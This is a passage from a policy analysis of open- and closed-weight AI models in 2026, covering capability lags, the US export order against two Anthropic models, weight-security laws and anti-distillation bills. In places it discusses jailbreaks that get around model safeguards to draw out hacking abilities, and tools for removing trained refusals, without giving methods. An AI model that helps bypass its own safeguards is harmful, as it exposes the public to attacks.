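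This disagreement depends partly on the type of attack. A software company can copy a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, so defenders may gain a lot from a model that finds flaws. But a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed. Even in cybersecurity, some defenders are much slower than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

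Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells access to closed models and open ones compete with them. The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that publishes open models, calling the list of companies that had not signed "far more interesting" than the list of those that had. But Amodei had held his view of open weights for years, and testing every capable model would also burden Anthropic. It would burden open developers more, because a model that barely passes the tests could still become dangerous after outsiders modify it.

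### Concentration of power

Supporters of open weights fear that a few companies will decide who may use the most capable models and for what. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the leading closed developers a duopoly in revenue and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The July letter adds that if the economy relies on a few closed models, one fault or breach could affect a large part of it.

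Open weights reduce this dependence, but they spread the use of models more widely than the ability to make them. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that training even Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices for computing power. They doubt that open models will make the markets for computing power and specialized chips less concentrated. Users also depend on a small number of companies for the next open model. If those companies stop publishing weights, users keep the old version but fall behind.

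Amodei is more worried that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States does and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open, since the most dangerous one might be a model that nobody outside the government ever sees. His main remedy is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A ban on open weights would not prevent a government from training a secret model, though published weights might give its army or police a better starting point.

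Brammer concluded that if developers believe the winner will take the whole market, the widest access makes them more likely to cut corners on safety. This supports common safety rules as much as closed weights, because companies with closed weights can compete in the same way.

### How much time does closure buy?

A developer that keeps its weights closed can give defenders time to prepare before a similar model becomes available without safeguards, but it can't stop others from catching up. How much time defenders get depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

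In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model lagged behind the leading model by four months on average. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model, and counted the days between the two dates as the lag.

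The test of "significantly better" was lenient. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. They also thought their estimate might be too low, since closed companies don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

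AISI measured the lag in cybersecurity alone and found it was four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this result less reliable because it used few networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

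The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. That became less certain in October 2026, when Epoch AI used a cybersecurity version of its index to estimate that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two organizations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

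Interconnects reports that the gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's general index has ranged from three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It criticizes such comparisons for testing coding models with simple standard tools instead of the software they were trained to use. Using that software could help either open or closed models more, so it isn't clear whether the estimates are too high or too low.

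All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open model now matches, not the time until an open model matches today's leader. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, equal to a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. After such a jump, open developers may need longer than usual to catch up. AISI likewise warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large gains in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

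Suppose a new closed model can find software flaws that earlier models missed, and an equally capable open model follows four months later. Defenders get access to the closed model on the first day and start repairing their software. The table shows how long attackers could use an unrestricted model before the repairs are finished, with a seven-month lag for comparison.

| Time defenders need | Weights published at once | Closed, four-month lag | Closed, seven-month lag |
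|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Three months exposed | Ready one month early | Ready four months early |
| Nine months | Nine months exposed | Five months exposed | Two months exposed |

Keeping the weights closed prevents the whole period of exposure if defenders need three months, but less than half of it if they need nine. In the nine-month case, the developer could shorten the exposure by letting defenders use the model before its general release. Two extra months would reduce it from five months to three.

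These figures assume that defenders use the time. If they spend two of the four months waiting for approval, even those who need only three months will finish a month late. The same organization may also face several deadlines at once. If a more capable model appears every four months and each requires nine months of repairs, defenders will be working on two or three sets of repairs at any time. They would have even less time if someone stole the weights or found a jailbreak.

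Four months would make little difference against the biological threat that Amodei describes, because preparing for it would take years. A single company can't gain that much time by keeping its weights closed. Every developer capable of making a model with the dangerous abilities would have to withhold it or remove those abilities before publishing it.

### Middle courses and who pays for them

The developer in the example could delay publishing its weights until defenders had finished their nine months of work. The wait would mostly hurt universities and small companies that need their own copy. The developer would lose less, since it could sell access in the meantime.

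With a four-month lag, other open models would have overtaken the model five months before its release. Publishing it would then add little risk but also little competition. Researchers could still use it to study that particular model or repeat old experiments. A fixed release date lets users plan but may come before the defences are ready. If the developer instead waits until it judges the release safe, it may keep finding reasons to wait while it earns money from the closed version.

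A provider can let approved researchers inspect a model's internal activity or fine-tune a copy on its servers without giving them the weights. Kembery and colleagues recommend developing such fine-tuning interfaces because the provider can later withdraw them. They also recommend that companies publish their criteria for granting and ending access. They warn that delay could be harmful if today's models are safe enough to study freely and later ones are not.

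The provider has to pay for the interface, the computing and the staff who review applications, and each additional researcher given access makes a leak somewhat more likely. Being refused also harms researchers, and a company may be tempted to refuse its critics. An outside panel could make those decisions, though it would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a risky request. The provider would also have to keep old versions of the model running so that others could check the results.

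An independent tester who deliberately jailbreaks a hosted model may break the provider's terms and risk a ban or a lawsuit. The provider could promise not to punish testers as long as they act in good faith, keep any dangerous output private and report what they find. Testers of open models need such a promise less, because they can work on their own copies without an account.

The promise would take away some of the company's control over its reputation, and its staff would have to distinguish real testers from attackers who claim to be testing. Customers could also suffer if a tester published a working jailbreak before the company had fixed the problem. Requiring testers to wait a fixed period before publishing would reduce that danger without letting the company suppress the finding. The wait would help less with an open model, since attackers could go on using the jailbreak against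 old copies.

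## What can governments require or forbid?

A government can order the provider of a hosted model to switch it off. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable models offline on the same day. Such an order would achieve little against a model with public weights, because the developer could not carry it out. Legal power over a model therefore depends largely on how much technical control someone still has over it.

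### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, a private notice from his department telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

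The government feared that hostile users would jailbreak Fable 5 and gain access to the hacking abilities that its safeguards block. The government's evidence was the report from Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software flaws. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* says this evidence convinced officials that serious jailbreaks were imminent. Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to a guide for businesses on Mondaq. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover, could do everything in the Amazon report.

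Officials had only days to judge a model that, without its safeguards, was better at finding and exploiting flaws than almost any human expert. A minor jailbreak might have been the first of many, so some caution was reasonable. Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The order would have let that criminal use the model if Anthropic had been able to tell which customers were American.

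On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 companies and federal agencies. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who its users were. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

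By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. (CyberScoop reports 99.9%, a more specific figure than Anthropic's claim supports.) Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did judge the old safeguards that strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker.

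Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

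No statute obliges Anthropic to keep these promises. They build on an executive order of 2 June, which invited developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But Anthropic had shown the government its models in advance and still received the export order, so taking part does not guarantee that a developer will avoid one. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary when Commerce can impose sudden export controls.

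At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but it warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticized the administration's approach as ad hoc. He pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was also allowing sales of advanced chips to China.

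Customers bore much of the burden. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June over losing access. A company may also have to control its own software, since an internal tool could breach the rules by forwarding a foreign employee's request to a restricted model, even if no one logs in to Claude. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Other providers may have to do the same if such orders become common.

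### Is using a hosted model an export?

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". For example, if an engineer in California shows a colleague from India a controlled chip design, the law treats this as an export to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

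The June order treated a customer's use of Fable 5 as a release of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because the customer sees only an answer and never the weights, the architecture or the code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports. They do so even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, much as a distiller learns from a model's answers.

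The law firm Mayer Brown takes a similar view in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. The order also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a restriction on all foreigners.

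Commerce could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release, but this argument fits bulk collection better than it fits a Canadian lawyer who asks for a summary. Another possible reply, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That is plausible for some answers, but the order applied to the models as a whole and named no such item.

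The critics have the better argument about the existing rules, but a court may never decide the question. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Anthropic had chosen to negotiate. A developer in Anthropic's position has good reason to negotiate even if it expects to win in court, because a lawsuit can take far longer than 18 days.

Congress could settle the matter through the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to TIMEWELL (2026), but had not become law by late November. Mayer Brown says the bill covers remote access to any item under the export rules. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, says it covers equipment, which would let Commerce license the rental of chips abroad but might not change the rules on using a model. Either way, the bill suggests that its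 supporters think Commerce currently lacks power over remote access.

### Exporting the weights themselves

Sending someone a file of weights fits the definition of an export much better, because the recipient gets the technology itself. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, since restricting their weights makes little sense when anyone can download a better model.

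Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of non-enforcement and TIMEWELL calls the status of the weights provision "in flux". In practice, no training threshold now decides whether a developer needs a licence to send weights abroad. Commerce can still impose a requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Fable 5, and can restrict dealings with particular foreign buyers.

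The resulting priorities are strange. In June 2026, the government restricted foreigners' use of a hosted model, even though the provider can cut off access at any moment. It has no standing rule on exporting closed weights, which is irreversible if the recipient keeps a copy. A developer that wants to run its model in a foreign data centre has to guess which destinations might lead the government to send a letter.

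### Who has to protect weights?

Export licensing doesn't stop theft, so governments also need developers to keep their weights secure. Three laws deal with this directly: the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), which legislators amended to follow California's closely.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
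|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| What they must protect | The model and its physical infrastructure, to an "adequate" level | Unreleased weights, by practices that the developer chooses and publishes | As in California |
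| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | No inspector; an emergency office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

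The European law covers more models. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU threshold and below the American ones. The possible fines are also much larger in Europe. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a European fine of 3% is $600 million, while an American fine of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. A small fine can still matter if the lawsuit reveals that a developer misled its customers, but the same money would not buy much security.

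The EU's code of practice explains what "adequate" could mean. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies with the Act in another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused. Signatories have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. These are roughly the attackers in RAND's third class, so signatories need something close to SL3, though the code doesn't use the term. If the Financial Times' sources were right that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, both may only just meet or narrowly miss the standard they agreed to.

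California requires less. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights and follow that description, but it may choose modest measures. It can be punished for false or broken promises, which gives some legal force to documents that used to be entirely voluntary. The law does not require the developer to withstand any particular attacker. A reader of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, can't tell whether a criminal syndicate could steal the company's weights.

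**Open models under these laws.** The AI Act exempts genuinely open models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, so the developer of a very large open model has to assess and reduce its dangers like any other developer. Under the code, the duty to secure the weights lasts until the developer publishes them. The duty also doesn't apply to a closed model that is less capable than some model already available for download. Both provisions are sensible, because securing weights protects nobody once the same abilities are public. But they also mean that each new open release can lower the legal security standard for less capable closed models.

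The American state laws may not last in their present form. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would generally leave more protective state laws standing, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would also override state AI laws.

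### US measures against distillation

American law does not clearly forbid distillation. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) explains why a provider would struggle to sue. Copyright requires a human author, so it does not protect a model's answers. Trade-secret law protects only secrets, and a provider shows its model's answers to any customer. However, in a case about insurance prices, a federal appeals court found it improper to collect 43 million publicly available quotes, more than an ordinary user could have gathered. A court might extend that reasoning to answers collected from a model, but the insurance case did not involve a customer who had paid for access.

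Contract law is more direct, since the large providers' terms forbid using their models' answers to train competing models. But these terms bind only the customer who accepted them. A developer that buys a collection of answers from a reseller may not have broken any contract.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use trade restrictions instead of private lawsuits. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or had supplied the attackers with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers. A committee of agencies would then vote on whether to add those caught in later attacks to the Entity List, whose members generally need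 a licence to receive controlled American technology. The president could also freeze attackers' assets in the United States.

The bill's broad definition of an attack covers anyone who takes a closed American model's capabilities to train another model by using false accounts, getting around access restrictions or breaking terms that forbid such training. Breaking the terms is enough on its own, so American companies would in effect write part of the definition. The definition could apply to a French start-up as easily as to a Chinese one. Commerce could infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests or from several accounts acting together. Providers already look for these signs, but large honest customers sometimes show them too. A mistake would harm a customer much more under this bill than under a provider's own rules, because it could lead to sanctions instead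 of a closed account.

The bill has wide support but has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it and the Commerce Department to put the accused companies on the Entity List.

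The US Commerce Department doesn't need a new law to blacklist a company. In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and listings would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Talks about listing Moonshot were then only preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. TechRadar reports that the White House had also held back from blacklisting DeepSeek, and expects a listing to anger American companies that use its cheap models. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation against Moonshot and argued that companies in both countries commonly distil models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

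A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bill would have the government's standards institute, NIST, develop voluntary defences against distillers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers rely on. Common standards could help providers recognize the same campaign on several platforms, but they would not penalize the people running it.

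### Restrictions on open weights

In December 2026, no US federal law generally prohibited developers from publishing their models' weights. Export rules exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review links this exemption to the First Amendment's free-speech protections, so a law against publishing weights would probably face a constitutional challenge. Much of the industry would probably oppose it too.

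Restrictions on *using* certain open models are more likely. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies. In a November report, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, recommended extending the exclusion to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also called for a national effort to develop American open-weight models, because they found no domestic alternatives that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. Congress had not enacted any of these recommendations.

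Several bills on AI safety could affect open weights without mentioning them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could use this power to stop a release, but it would come too late for weights already online.
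- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. If "their systems" included copies that other people run, no company could publish weights and comply.
- Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. It might cover tools for removing a model's trained refusals, and researchers who test safeguards would then need an exemption.

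The prospects of these bills were uncertain. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and were due to take over in January 2027, but President Trump had resisted measures that might slow the industry. The accord he signed with six technology executives in September relied on voluntary steps such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

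### What these rules can reach

Governments have the most influence over foreign developers that have something to lose in their jurisdiction. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so a developer with European customers risks losing money or market access if it ignores the rules. A laboratory that only posts files online and sells nothing in Europe has far less to lose. California and New York likewise have less influence over companies with no staff, assets or customers there.

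The United States also has influence through chip exports. Since 19 November, a Commerce rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. This could slow the training of a future model, or make a stolen one more expensive to run at scale. It can't affect abilities a developer has already acquired, and Chinese companies could in time buy more of their processors at home. It also doesn't affect smaller models, because their users don't need a data centre.

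Governments have little control over model files that are already public. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can only remove its own download page, not the copies that people already have. A government can make large companies stop using such a model, because they have auditors, employees who might report them and reputations to protect, but it still has to find out who uses it. The House investigation learned that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. Customers could not easily have noticed this. The committee chairmen therefore proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. It would help with honest suppliers, but not with criminals who run models at home.

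The law can do even less about a stolen copy that the thief keeps private. Prosecutors can pursue an employee who is still in the country, as they did with Linwei Ding, but the threat of prison may not deter someone if a foreign competitor offers them a fortune. A foreign intelligence agency won't appear in court. Sanctions could stop a foreign company from openly selling services based on stolen weights, if the owner can prove where the weights came from.

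Legal duties to deal with stolen models are most useful before the theft and immediately after it. A law can require defences that make theft harder, and it can require the victim to report a theft so that other developers and governments can prepare. Signatories of the EU code must report the theft of a model's weights within five days of learning of it. California requires a report only when the theft has led to death or injury, so a developer that discovers a theft by a foreign government may have no duty to tell California if no one has been hurt.
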